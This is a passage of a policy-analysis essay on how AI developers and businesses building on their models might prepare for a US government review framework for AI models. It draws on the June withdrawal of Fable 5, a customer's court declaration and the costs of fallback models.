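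Under the submission calculation, this developer has almost no reason to take part, because the government could not recall the weights once they are published. This also makes the model more dangerous to others than a closed one. Before publishing the weights, the developer should test the model with the safeguards removed, and again after extra training on hacking tasks, because some users will make both changes.

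A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it through its own service for three weeks and then posting the weights. If testers or customers found a serious problem in those weeks, the developer could still withhold the weights. However, the model would be closed during that period and might fall within the framework, so the developer should ask about that beforehand.

### A business that builds on other companies' models

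*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), submitted to the court hearing the records suit, describes how the June withdrawal of Fable 5 affected one customer, Legion. Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, discovered in the middle of his work that the model was gone, and Legion had received no notice. He had four large projects under way, and two of his engineers were also using the model. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5. If it had, its customers, who are lawyers with court deadlines, would have lost their software too.

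Changing models takes Legion weeks because it tunes its instructions, tests and legal logic to the behaviour of one model. Hayes and colleagues advise businesses to build systems that let them swap models, but for a company of Legion's size, doing so means taking engineers off the product. Rothrock considered using several suppliers and running models on Legion's own machines, but could not tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful without knowing what triggers a suspension.

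As a hypothetical example, if a fallback costs $60,000 a year and a suspension without one would cost $600,000, the fallback saves money on average when the yearly chance of a suspension is above 10%. Nobody outside the government can say whether the real chance is 1% or 20%.

A business can avoid some of this guesswork by protecting only what its customers use every day. Legion could keep a tested backup model for drafting court documents and accept a slowdown in its own programming. The backup should come from a different developer, since the June directive affected two of Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open-weight model running on the company's own hardware would be even safer from a sudden shutdown, if it is good enough for the work.

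Businesses with foreign staff, such as Legion, should also check which work they could move to staff in the United States, and whether their supplier can verify those people.

### Whether early preparation entrenches a bad standard

Voluntary schemes can become hard for companies to avoid. TechTarget gives the examples of FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, and SOC 2, a kind of audit report on a company's security controls. Neither began as a requirement, but both now influence which suppliers companies choose. If the largest AI developers plan their launches around a secret framework, buyers may come to expect it, and smaller companies will have to follow terms they did not help write. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who expects the administration's approach to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

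This is a good reason for developers to be selective. Testing a model for hacking ability, keeping records and rehearsing a withdrawal would be useful under any standard and do not strengthen this one, whereas submitting models under secret terms does. OpenAI's public objection in June seems to have changed little, since officials were still approving early users in September.

A developer that submits a model for government review can also publish when it submitted the model, how long the review took and what kinds of changes officials requested. If several developers did this, outsiders would learn some of what the government has withheld. A developer should therefore resist any confidentiality term that covers the existence and length of a review, as opposed to the test results.

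### Whether it is safer to wait for the rules

The European postponement of rules for high-risk AI favoured companies that had waited. A developer could conclude that it should do nothing until a rule is final, which is roughly right for proposals.

Waiting for the final text is bad advice for duties that already apply, and the events of June suggest it is also bad advice for the federal review. Officials intervened twice that month without waiting for the framework. A company that was waiting would have been no safer and would have had no plan when the request came.

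Developers should also start with the tasks that they can't do quickly later. Clearances take time to obtain, and a company can't quickly reconstruct in 2028 why its staff judged a model safe in 2027. Anything that depends on the exact wording of a rule can wait until that wording exists. For example, a company can fill in a form in an afternoon once a regulator publishes it.
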